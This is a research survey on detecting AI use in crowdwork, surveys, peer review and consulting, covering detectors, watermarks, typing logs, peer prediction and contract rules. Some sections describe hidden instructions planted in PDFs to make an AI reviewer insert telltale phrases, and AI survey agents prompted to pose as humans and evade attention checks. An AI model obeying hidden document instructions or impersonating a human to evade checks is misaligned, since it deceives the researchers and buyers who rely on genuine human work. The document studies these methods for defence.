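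Without a detector, people generally find it harder to tell whether AI wrote a text. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five admissions officers to rate how likely each of up to 100 essays was to be AI-written. Their AUROC was 0.70, measured against GPTZero's verdicts because nobody knew for certain who had written the essays. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. The contractors whom OpenAI tells to check training data without a detector may do better, since they read chatbot text all day.

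### Edited text

AI detectors classify text by its wording, which an AI may have changed without contributing any of the ideas. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model improve the prose of 642 abstracts of academic papers. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After the model had improved them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 80% of the improved versions and GPTZero 49%.

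Karr and colleagues describe this as honest editing that detectors penalize, which is only partly fair. They told the model to rewrite the abstract and make it sound more human, which is more than many authors want when they ask for help with grammar. But the result is still a problem for any buyer who allows polishing and forbids AI-written content, because a flag doesn't show which of the two happened. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) makes the same objection to polish-only rules in academic reviewing.

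Karr and colleagues also ran the AI-written abstracts through commercial software that rewrites text to avoid detection, after which the two detectors flagged at most 4% of them. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas tried a different rewriting product. GPTZero then missed about half or more of the AI text in most categories, but Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages. Detectors and rewriting software both change every few months, so neither result is likely to hold for long. For now, a worker who pays for such software has a good chance of avoiding detection, and detectors may well flag an honest worker who had a chatbot tidy up their English.

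### Short answers

Many survey answers are a sentence or less, which gives a classifier little text to analyse. Jabarian and Imas tested passages of under 50 words separately. On reviews and blog posts of this length, Pangram missed between 0% and 7% of the AI passages, depending on the type of text and the model that wrote it, and GPTZero missed between 0% and 20%. Each detector wrongly flagged up to about 3% of the human passages. Originality.ai did not score some passages because they were too short.

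An AI-written review is easier to recognise than a survey answer from an agent that plays a particular person. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, started with three real surveys from before 2020 and produced AI versions of the answers in three ways:

- a model answered each question knowing nothing about the respondent;
- a model polished the respondent's own answer;
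- an agent received a description of the respondent's style and interests, then filled in the whole survey as that person.

None of the six detectors tested was commercial. The best ones had AUROCs of about 0.8 to 0.9 on answers written from the question alone, and 0.64 to 0.74 on polished answers. On agents that imitated a person, the best detector in each setting averaged only 0.61.

Looking at all of a respondent's answers together worked better. In one survey, people typically filled in two of the optional text boxes, while the agents filled in ten. The agents' answers also varied less in length and were seldom just one or two words. Wang and colleagues combined four such clues and compared each respondent with five people known to be human, which raised the average AUROC to 0.75. With the threshold set to flag 5% of human respondents, this method caught 28% of the agents, compared with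 12% for the best text detectors. Although clearly better, the method is still a poor basis for rejecting anyone's work.

### Bias against non-native writers

The best-known evidence of bias comes from 2023, when Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. This was probably because the TOEFL essays had lower perplexity, meaning their wording was easier to predict, as it tends to be when writers have a smaller vocabulary. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich their vocabulary, and more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them.

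*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) shows that many open detectors still fail on writing by non-native English speakers. The researchers ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to Wordvice, an editing company, before ChatGPT existed. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. One of the three researchers works for Wordvice, which supplied the data and may benefit if people believe that unedited English could get them flagged for using AI.

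The 100% figure is weak evidence of bias, though, because a detector that flags every human text has a badly set threshold, and the study had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison. The study's comparison of each manuscript with a version corrected by a native-speaking editor is more useful. Editing lowered MAGE's false-positive rate from 17% to 8% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25% to 32%. These detectors react to style, but not all of them are more likely to flag unpolished English.

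The evidence on current commercial detectors is more reassuring. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero and Pangram on application essays for an American master's programme, including essays from the three years before applicants could have used ChatGPT. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of these earlier applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. The rate was no higher for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. Bias against non-native speakers may also depend on the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were less predictable than those by native speakers, the reverse of the result for English.

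The admissions essays were 250 to 500 words long, much longer than most survey answers. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Turnitin has an interest in the result, but if the finding is right, the bias may persist in the short texts that crowdworkers write. Anecdotal reports also describe people and detectors mistaking autistic writers' work for AI, but nobody seems to have measured how often.

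Even an unbiased detector will flag more non-native writers if they use AI more. In the 2025 admissions round, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones, although the programme banned AI. Some of those flagged probably used it mainly to fix their English. If a buyer allows that kind of help, many of the people a detector flags will have followed the rules.

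### Watermarks and signed records of origin

An AI developer can make its model's text easier to recognise by building in a watermark. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, in a different way for each word, and the model slightly favours words from one half. Readers don't notice this, but someone with the key can count how many words come from the favoured half. In human text, about half do. If 130 words out of 200 do, the text almost certainly carries the watermark, since fewer than one human text in 50,000 would reach that number by chance. In a 20-word survey answer, the same proportion is 13 words, and about 13% of human answers would have at least that many.

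The watermark is in the choice of words, so it survives when someone copies the text or retypes it exactly, but thorough paraphrasing removes it. A missing watermark is weak evidence that the worker didn't use AI, because they may have used a chatbot that doesn't add one, or an open model with watermarking switched off.

A signed record of origin works differently. It typically involves four steps:

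1. The program that creates a document calculates a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character.
2. The program adds a note of what created the document and signs both with a secret key.
3. It stores the signed record in the file.
4. The recipient's software recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature.

This can work well as long as people pass on the file. But a worker who copies or retypes a chatbot's answer into a survey form sends only the words, without the record. The developer could instead keep fingerprints of everything its chatbot writes and let buyers look them up, but changing one comma would produce a different fingerprint.

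Signed records are more useful to honest writers than to buyers who suspect dishonest ones. A freelancer could use them to show when each draft was written and in which program. But even a record showing that a person typed every word would not prove that they composed the text, because they could have copied it from another screen.

### Typing and pasting

A survey page can record keystrokes, pasted text and switches to another browser tab. The crowdworker studies described earlier identified many of their suspected AI users from such logs. Because the logs show how text was entered, regardless of its style or length, they can reveal a pasted five-word answer, which is too short for any text classifier to assess.

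Pasting doesn't prove AI use, and paste logs can miss an answer that the worker retypes. In *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, Anders, Buder and colleagues (2026) recommend logging as one of several defences against chatbot help. They warn that restrictions on pasting can obstruct participants who rely on assistive technology, and that tracking behaviour raises privacy concerns. They suggest analysing such data on the spot where possible, without storing it for long.

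### Instructions that only an AI reads

A hidden-instruction test uses text that people don't see but an AI reads, instructing the AI to give a telltale answer. The organisers of ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, used one to check their peer reviewers and described it in a statement, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). Some reviewers were allowed to use AI to help them understand papers and polish their reviews. Others worked under a complete ban, which they had all said they would accept.

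For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF for any AI to include both in its review. The probability of drawing a given pair is less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use the right two phrases by coincidence. A person also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was commenting on it.

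The test caught 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban, with 795 reviews between them. Fifty-one of them had used AI in more than half of their reviews. The conference deleted the offending reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the person reviewing in return for each paper's submission had broken the rule.

Agarwal and colleagues put the 795 reviews at about 1% of all reviews. Since the full set includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI, the rate was higher among those who had agreed not to. The test also misses many cases, because it works only if the reviewer gives the PDF to an AI and leaves the phrases in the review. In trials, most models obeyed the instruction to include the phrases more than 80% of the time, but not always. The method was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The organisers say the test may have caught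 only the most careless users.

A second conference, NeurIPS 2026, did something similar, and some reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one of them, Sören Auer, saw the hidden text after converting a paper to another format. He assumed the authors had planted it to get a favourable review and initially rejected the paper, but withdrew his objection when he found hidden text in a second paper. Auer thinks setting traps for reviewers damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML check, says researchers there overwhelmingly supported it.

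The telltale phrases that The Transmitter quotes from NeurIPS include "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write. Unless the organisers looked for a rare combination of phrases, the NeurIPS test would be more likely than ICML's to flag an innocent reviewer.

### Questions that an AI answers too well

Ordinary survey attention checks seldom catch an AI, because it reads every question. Westwood (2025) gave his AI agent 20 standard checks, 300 times each. It passed 99.8% of the 6,000 attempts, and its 10 mistakes were all on the same two checks. The agent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, with a prompt of about 500 words that told it to answer as an invented person with a given age, income and education.

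Some researchers therefore ask for something that is easy for an AI but nearly impossible for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly or writing a program in an old computer language, and treat a correct answer as evidence of AI use. Westwood's agent declined such tasks 97.7% of the time, in varied wording, because it had been prompted to show human limitations. It attempted a calculus problem most often, but still declined 88% of the time. It always typed 17 when asked to type 17 if it was human and the first digits of pi if it was an AI.

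The opposite approach is to ask about something that AI gets wrong. Anders and colleagues use a picture that resembles a famous optical illusion in which two equal circles seem to differ in size. In their version the circles visibly differ, but the AI agents mistook the picture for the illusion and answered that the circles were equal. Such a test works only until models improve, and researchers won't know when it has stopped working unless they recheck it regularly.

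### Twelve tests on seven platforms

Westwood showed that one AI agent could pass many existing checks. In a study published in PNAS in October 2026, Zhang and colleagues looked for checks that would still work. They put 12 tests into one survey and gave it to 211 people in person, to several kinds of AI agent, and to respondents on seven online platforms.

They kept a test only if it was failed by fewer than 2% of the people in the room and more than 40% of ordinary commercial agents. Five tests met this standard: typing behaviour, a multi-part version of the questions that AI answers too well, two hidden instructions, and reCAPTCHA, a Google service that estimates whether a visitor is a bot. The other seven either caught almost no agents or wrongly flagged more than 16% of the people.

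| Source of respondents | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

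The false-positive rate of 2.4% comes from only five people, so the true rate could be from about 1% to 5%. The 2.4% estimate may also be slightly too low, because Zhang and colleagues used the same 211 people to choose the tests and to measure how often people fail them. Human respondents online can also fail by looking up or pasting answers, so the platform figures are better evidence of differences between platforms than of the exact number of agents on any one platform.

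Besides the six agents whose designers had not seen the tests, the five tests caught every commercial agent that worked alone, including those running an improved version of Westwood's prompt. Agents avoided detection more often with a person's help. ChatGPT Atlas did so in a third of its assisted runs, although a flaw in the survey's design may have contributed. This matters for crowdwork, where the account holder is usually at the keyboard.

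Only one agent escaped detection every time. Its designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey, but did not try to get it past reCAPTCHA. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run to earn $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such agents are unlikely to be common yet, and advise researchers to keep changing their tests so that nobody can prepare for them.

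### Agents that cost almost nothing to run

The $6.23 figure is reassuring only while capable agents remain expensive. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents, 40 times each, on a survey that 3,242 people on Prolific had already taken. Three combined a freely downloadable model with free browser-control software and ran on the researchers' own computer, so their only running cost was electricity. The commercial agents cost between about $0.05 and $1.81 per survey.

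The survey paid people £0.75, and the three free agents typically took 5 to 10 minutes to complete it. If one ran nonstop and nobody caught it, it would earn roughly £4 to £9 an hour. The owner would need a computer with a high-end graphics card, a steady supply of surveys, and an account that the platform trusted.

All nine agents failed at least one check, but no single check caught all of them reliably. One hidden instruction always caught the free agents but never the four fully commercial ones. Recording attempts to paste text always caught two of the commercial agents but never the free ones. A researcher using only one of these checks would have missed at least four of the nine agents completely.

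In the study by Rilla and colleagues, the agents' writing distinguished them from people more clearly than their timing or ratings did, and the free agents differed most. Wang and colleagues found that detectors did little better than chance on answers from agents imitating real people. Both findings can be true because Rilla and colleagues compared the average answer of 40 runs with the average human answer, and two groups can have clearly different averages even when many individual answers could have come from either. Their agents also had only a basic persona to follow, while those of Wang and colleagues had a detailed portrait of a real respondent.

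These results don't overturn those of Zhang and colleagues, because the agents that escaped detection were not the cheap ones. A researcher who combines several checks would catch all nine. But the agents ran in January and February 2026 on models that were already behind the best available, and nobody had adapted them to avoid the checks, so an undetected agent may not always cost more than a survey pays.

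### How many flags are right

A buyer who flags a piece of work needs to know how likely it is that AI was really involved. This depends on the test's error rates and on how common AI use is in the first place:

share of flags that are right = *s* × *p* ÷ (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

where *s* is the sensitivity, *f* is the false-positive rate and *p* is the share of work done with AI. Suppose a test catches 95% of AI-assisted work and wrongly flags 2.4% of human work, the rate that Zhang and colleagues measured in person. The table shows what happens with 10,000 submissions.

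| Share of work done with AI | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 238 | 29% |
| 5% | 475 | 228 | 68% |
| 10% | 950 | 216 | 81% |
| 40% | 3,800 | 144 | 96% |

A flag is stronger evidence of AI use on platforms where AI use is more common. At the 1% rate of ChatGPT use in the donated Prolific records, seven out of ten flags would be wrong. At 40%, close to the share of MTurk respondents who failed the tests, almost all flags would be right.

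When AI use is rare, lowering a test's false-positive rate helps far more than raising its sensitivity. If AI use is at 1%, raising sensitivity from 95% to 100% increases the share of correct flags only from 29% to 30%. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead increases that share to 91%. ICML could therefore act on its flags even though its test missed many offenders. Jabarian and Imas recommend that buyers decide what false-positive rate they can accept, then choose the detector that misses the least AI text at that rate.

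Testing a worker repeatedly makes a false accusation more likely. If an honest worker submits 100 tasks and each has an independent 2.4% chance of being wrongly flagged, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.976¹⁰⁰, or 91%. A platform that banned workers after a single flag would therefore ban most honest workers who submitted that many tasks.

Requiring two different tests to agree would reduce this risk. If each has a 2.4% false-positive rate and their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag about one in 1,700 human submissions. With AI use at 1%, 94% of the double flags would be correct. Two text classifiers may both wrongly flag the same unusual writer, so a classifier and a typing log are a better pair. But someone who retypes a chatbot's answer may leave a normal typing log, and a buyer who requires both flags would miss that person.

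## Detecting AI use when the answer is only a label

When the answer is a single click, there is no text for a classifier to analyse and no typing to log. Velutharambath and colleagues report that, of the 44 researchers in the crowdsourcing survey who had noticed AI-generated answers, 63.6% had recognised an AI-like writing style and 43.2% had found answers too fluent or generic. A rating shows neither sign, yet about half of the AI-assisted submissions in the donated Prolific records involved choices, ratings or exact answers.

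Another sign, several workers giving very similar answers, does carry over to labels, and 31.8% of the same group had noticed it. But honest workers who judge the same item also tend to agree, so a buyer has to work out how much of the agreement comes from workers asking the same chatbot.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores workers by how their answers correlate with other workers' answers, without using the right answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005, but their version required the buyer to know beforehand how people's answers were related. Dasgupta and Ghosh removed that requirement for yes/no questions in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) by having each worker answer several questions.

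Simply counting agreements would reward laziness. If 5% of messages are toxic, two workers who click "not toxic" every time without reading will agree on all of them. Dasgupta and Ghosh therefore subtract the agreement between answers to different questions:

score = agreement on the same question − agreement on different questions

The two lazy workers agree just as often on different messages, so they score zero.

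Suppose half the messages are toxic, and honest workers judge each message correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of messages. One worker's answer about one message matches the other's answer about a different message 50% of the time. Their score is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18, and the buyer can calculate it without knowing which messages are toxic.

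On a five-point scale, a strict count would treat ratings of 2 and 3 for the same reply as a disagreement. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) instead use "correlated agreement", which counts two answers as agreeing if they occur together on the same question more often than chance would predict. In 325,523 peer assessments from online courses, the strict count reliably favoured honest grading for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with more. On the rest, graders could have gained by merging neighbouring grades.

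Shnayder and colleagues proved that with correlated agreement, no strategy beats honest answers on average, and anyone who answers without looking at the question scores zero. But the proof assumes that workers can learn about a question only by doing the work. A chatbot gives them a label that depends on the question, with almost no effort on their part.

### When several workers copy the same chatbot

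Suppose two workers copy their labels from one chatbot, which labels about 70% of the messages correctly. They agree on every message, so they score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, nearly three times the honest pair's score. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) describe the general problem in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Workers can coordinate on something easier to observe than quality, such as the length of an essay, and earn more than they would by judging honestly.

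A single copier does not gain. The chatbot and an honest worker agree on 62% of messages (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), so a copier whose peer is honest scores only 0.12. If a share *c* of the workers copy, the average scores are

honest worker = 0.18 × (1 − *c*) + 0.12 × *c*

copier = 0.12 × (1 − *c*) + 0.50 × *c*

Workers who copy tend to score higher than honest workers once *c* passes about 14%. In the summarising experiment, about 16% of workers used AI despite a ban and a technical obstacle. At that rate, a vendor that dropped its lowest scorers would tend to drop honest workers and keep the copiers.

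### Removing the agreement that an AI explains

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapted correlated agreement to this situation. Their paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference under the slightly different title *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. The method has four steps:

1. The buyer has an AI label the questions, or a sample of them. The AI's label for a question is called *Z*.
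2. For each question a worker answered, the buyer picks a random peer who answered it too, and adds 1 if their answers agree.
3. The buyer picks another question that the peer answered and that has the same *Z*. If the peer's answer to that question agrees with the worker's answer to the original one, the buyer subtracts 1.
4. The buyer averages the results for each value of *Z*, then combines the averages according to how common each value is.

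The only change from ordinary peer prediction is that the comparison question must have the same *Z*. In the example, 70% of the messages that the AI labels toxic really are toxic. An honest worker calls 62% of them toxic, so two honest workers who look at different messages from this group agree 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²). Two copiers give every message in the group the same label.

| | Two honest workers | Two workers copying the AI |
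|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the same question | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Agreement on different questions | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Ordinary score** | **0.18** | **0.50** |
| Agreement on different questions with the same *Z* | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| **Conditioned score** | **0.15** | **0** |

A copier also scores zero when the peer is honest, because the copied label adds nothing to *Z*. Honest workers therefore score higher on average than copiers, no matter how many others copy, as long as some of their peers are honest. A worker who copies a random half of the answers scores about 0.08 with honest peers. Workers who click at random also score zero, so a low score suggests that a worker contributed little but doesn't show that they used AI.

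The copiers' score of zero depends on the buyer's AI giving the same labels as the AI they copied. Suppose two workers copy identical labels from a chatbot, but the buyer's AI gives the same label on only 90% of the questions. The copiers still agree on every shared question, but they agree on only 82% of different questions with the same *Z* (0.9² + 0.1²). They score 0.18, which is more than the honest pair's 0.15. If the two AIs are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their labels match on 58% of questions and the copiers score 0.49, almost as much as with no correction.

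### Simple copying and strategic mixing

Zhang, Pang and colleagues prove two guarantees. The broader one covers any worker strategy. It requires that once the buyer knows *Z*, a copied label reveals almost nothing more about the right answer or about other workers' copied labels. No strategy can then beat honest work by more than a margin of error, but the margin grows very quickly with the number of possible labels. If each of the three error terms in the formula is 0.01, the margin for a five-point scale is 3.25, which makes the guarantee meaningless because a score can't exceed 1.

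The narrower guarantee covers simple copying, in which a worker answers some questions honestly and copies or guesses the rest. It requires that, among questions with the same *Z*, two honest workers have more in common than two copiers, or than an honest worker and a copier. The example meets this condition because two honest workers score 0.15 and the other two pairs score 0.

Strategic mixing means forming a judgement and then combining it with the chatbot's, for instance by answering "toxic" if either of them says so. Zhang, Pang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because the worker has to do all the work first. That is a fair point about deliberate manipulation, but people may also mix the two without any strategy, and the narrower guarantee doesn't cover them. For example, the annotators studied by Schroeder and colleagues moved strongly towards an AI's suggestions without working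 any faster.

### Tests on two sets of labels

Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the method on two existing datasets. In one, MTurk workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments on political news were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the other, people on Prolific had compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot replies on a five-point scale. Two ordinary labellers and two experts had judged each pair.

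Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small models from the Gemma, Mistral and Phi families) labeled every question three times. One run served as the buyer's *Z* and the other two as copied labels. The two copied runs were statistically dependent even with *Z* known, so the conditions for the broader guarantee failed.

When *Z* came from the copied model, the condition for simple copying held in every case except GPT-4 on the chatbot comparisons. There, two copies shared slightly more than two people did (0.26 against 0.23, on a scale that doubles the scores used above). The condition held only narrowly for GPT-3.5 on the toxicity labels (0.161 for copies against 0.167 for people).

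The researchers then replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied an AI on every question, up to 20% clicked at random, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen real worker outscores a randomly chosen cheater of any kind.

| Model copied | Toxicity, ordinary | Toxicity, conditioned | Chatbot replies, ordinary | Chatbot replies, conditioned |
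|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Mistral | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The conditioned score helped most with GPT-4 on the chatbot replies, the task closest to RLHF. In the worst tenth of those trials, ordinary peer prediction had an AUROC of 0.43 or lower, so it tended to rank cheaters above real workers. The conditioned score's AUROC in its worst tenth was 0.77 or lower. Two sets of labels copied from GPT-4 had more in common than two sets from people, but the conditioned score could still do well because copiers were a minority, so most of the peers they were compared with were human.

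An older method, which estimates the right answers and each worker's error rate together, did as well or better on the chatbot replies unless the cheaters copied GPT-4. Its AUROC was 0.92 to 0.97 for the other four models but only 0.68 for GPT-4. The weaker models' labels probably differed enough from people's to stand out, which seems less likely with the chatbots workers use now.

A buyer might prefer simply to look for workers whose labels match the AI's too closely. The researchers tried a similar shortcut that counts a worker's agreement with peers only when the agreed label differs from *Z*. Its AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.94, depending on the model and the type of label. It has trouble with random clickers because they often differ from the AI and sometimes agree with a peer by luck.

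These results are too weak to justify rejecting individual workers. If the scores of honest workers and cheaters followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 would catch about a fifth of the cheaters at a false-positive rate of 1%. The scores are more useful for choosing whose work to audit or for comparing batches of labels from different vendors.

The tests also gave the buyer an advantage, because the copied labels and *Z* came from the same model with the same prompt, whereas real workers write their own prompts. But some of the original workers may have been using AI or clicking carelessly, which would make the method look worse than it is.

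The same idea can also apply to written judgements. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scores a review of an academic paper by how much more it helps an AI predict another review than the paper's abstract does. On average, GPT-4's reviews scored lower than human ones, and GPT-3.5's scored lower still.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues had GPT-4 reduce each review to 19 marks, each recording praise, criticism or silence on a point such as novelty. Their correction helped here too, though human reviews disagreed so much that the researchers see a lot of room for improvement. The marks can stay the same when a reviewer has a chatbot polish the wording, which is an advantage over text classifiers.

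### Workers who use a different chatbot

A buyer who doesn't know which chatbot workers use can collect labels from several chatbots, score each worker using each chatbot's labels, and keep the worker's lowest score. An honest worker should score reasonably well every time, while a worker who copies from a chatbot should score badly at least once. This worked in a test where the cheaters chose at random between two models, but the buyer had labels from both.

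If every cheater used a different model, their labels would have less in common and older methods could detect them. The hardest case for the buyer is a large group of workers who share a chatbot the buyer hasn't tried. A new model release could create such a group within days, and even a chatbot the buyer has tried may answer differently after an update.

### Too few shared questions

The method can't score a worker whose questions nobody else answered, and many buyers pay for only one label per item. Even with shared questions, chance has a large effect on scores from short jobs. If the buyer makes one comparison of each kind per question, the standard error of an honest worker's score in the example is about 0.68 ÷ √*n* for *n* questions. With 20 questions it is 0.15, as large as the gap between honest workers and copiers. With 180, roughly the average in the chatbot comparisons, it is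 0.05. Using several peers per question would reduce this error.

A task with more possible labels also requires more data, because the buyer has to learn which pairs of answers count as agreement. In the analysis by Shnayder and colleagues, the number of questions needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows with the cube of the number of labels. By that formula, a five-point scale needs about 16 times as many questions as a yes/no choice.

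The buyer's AI doesn't have to label every question. When 15% of workers copied an AI, labelling half the questions was enough to beat ordinary peer prediction in all but one of the combinations tested, and in some cases labelling a fifth was enough.

### People who agree no more than AIs do

An honest worker earns a positive score only if their labels have something in common with other people's labels that the AI's label misses. As the AI improves, it misses less. The table keeps the honest workers in the example at 80% accuracy and changes only the AI.

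| AI accuracy | Two honest workers | Two copiers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.15 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.12 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.06 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

At 90%, the buyer would need about five times as many questions as at 70% to separate honest workers from copiers equally well. At 100%, the buyer could not tell them apart. That matters little for factual labels, but it is a serious failure when the buyer wants independent human judgements and the AI happens to predict the usual answer.

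*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) presents a test of whether a model can replace one member of a group of annotators without noticeably changing how much the group agrees. If a model passes, a buyer can't detect it from agreement alone. Nakamura and colleagues' study suggests that this may be common in political science, since most of their models agreed with the three PhD students about as well as the students agreed with each other.

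The method can also penalise honest people with unusual opinions. It treats workers as interchangeable, so a worker from a small community who finds a comment offensive when most others don't may score as badly as someone who clicks at random. A developer that removed low scorers could lose the people it hired to represent that community.

Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler approach: the buyer checks a random share of the work against a trusted evaluator's answers and pays for the rest unconditionally. They prove that this gives stronger incentives than many peer-prediction schemes while needing fewer trusted answers. It suits grading, where a teaching assistant can mark a sample of essays, but not personal preferences, which have no trusted answers.

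## Contracts, disclosure rules and their enforcement

A buyer who can't tell from the answers whether workers used AI can still ban it in the contract and penalise anyone who breaks the rule. The ban helps only if workers know what it covers and stand to lose more than they save by ignoring it.

### What counts as using AI

The Department of Finance's *Schedule 6* (2025) is an order form for Australian federal agencies that hire consultancies from a government-wide panel. It gives the agency a choice of two clauses on AI. The first lets the consultancy use AI within limits the agency has approved. Under the second, the consultancy "must not use any AI Systems in the delivery of the Ordered Services".

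The form defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as content or recommendations. ChatGPT clearly qualifies, and on a literal reading so do machine translation, most search engines and the grammar checker in a modern word processor. Few consultancies could write a report without any of these, so a firm that accepts the ban has to guess which tools the agency objects to. If the agency tries to punish a breach, the firm can reply that every supplier breaks the rule.

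Mercor told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects". This wording is narrower but still ambiguous, since a contractor who asks a chatbot to explain a medical term may not think of that as completing the project. The rule for reviewers on OpenAI projects is easier to follow because it names Grammarly and AI translation.

A contract can also specify which steps annotators may use AI for, instead of which AI products they may use. It might let them have an AI translate the instructions and correct spelling, but not ask it which reply is better or why. Such a rule doesn't need updating when a new chatbot appears.

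### The screenwriters' agreement

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of US screenwriters, negotiated rules on AI with the Hollywood studios after a strike in 2023. The agreement covers only generative AI, which produces new content, and not the older kinds of AI used for visual effects. *Schedule 6* is broader and covers almost any software that learns. *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers' Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces the WGA text.

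A writer must get the company's consent before using generative AI, and the company may refuse, for instance because AI material could weaken its copyright. A company that gives a writer AI-produced material to work from must disclose that, and it can't require a writer to use a program like ChatGPT to write a script.

The agreement also prevents a studio from cutting a writer's fee by openly starting from an AI draft. Normally, a writer who rewrites someone else's screenplay earns less than one who writes a new one. But if the first draft came from an AI, the studio must pay at least the minimum for a new screenplay, plus a supplement that applies when the writer received no earlier material. The studio could still try to pass the draft off as a person's work, but it would then need a plausible author when the credits were settled.

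A new agreement runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030, according to the WGA. The WGA's *Know Your Rights* page (last updated in November 2026) says the agreement keeps all the 2023 protections. The one addition concerns AI training. Under the text published by the WGA, a studio that sells an outside company a licence to train a public, commercial AI system on writers' scripts must notify the guild in writing, and must meet to discuss the licence if the guild asks.

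### Government purchasing rules

Australia had optional AI clauses for government contracts before Deloitte delivered its faulty report. AGS's *Legal update no. 327* (2025), from the government's law office, describes a set published in March 2025, after Deloitte's contract of December 2024. These clauses require a supplier to get the buyer's approval to use AI, check the output and keep records. After the case became public, the government announced that firms on its main consultancy panel would have to declare any planned use of AI when they quote for work, as Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* reports.

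Under *Schedule 6*, a firm that wants to use AI must fill in a table listing the systems, the purpose and extent of their use, the government data they will process, and who will oversee them. The firm may use AI only to the extent the agency approves. If Deloitte had worked under this clause, it would have had to declare the AI it used on the citations as well as the tool for analysing code.

*The DTA's Model AI Clauses*, by the law firm Mallesons, warns agencies not to copy the March 2025 clauses without thinking them through. Read strictly, the clauses require approval even when a consultant uses AI for background research, so an agency that insists on approving every use separately could delay a large project. Suppliers may also pass on the cost of keeping detailed records. Mallesons still recommends that agencies require notice of AI use in all contracts for goods and services, because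 a supplier whose contract doesn't mention AI may well be using it already.

A complete ban also has drawbacks. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) reminds agencies that excluding AI could make a project slower and more expensive. An unenforced ban also favours dishonest bidders. Suppose an honest firm needs 100 hours at A$200 an hour, so it bids A$20,000. A firm that plans to use AI secretly needs only 60 hours, so it can bid A$16,000, win the contract and still earn A$267 an hour.

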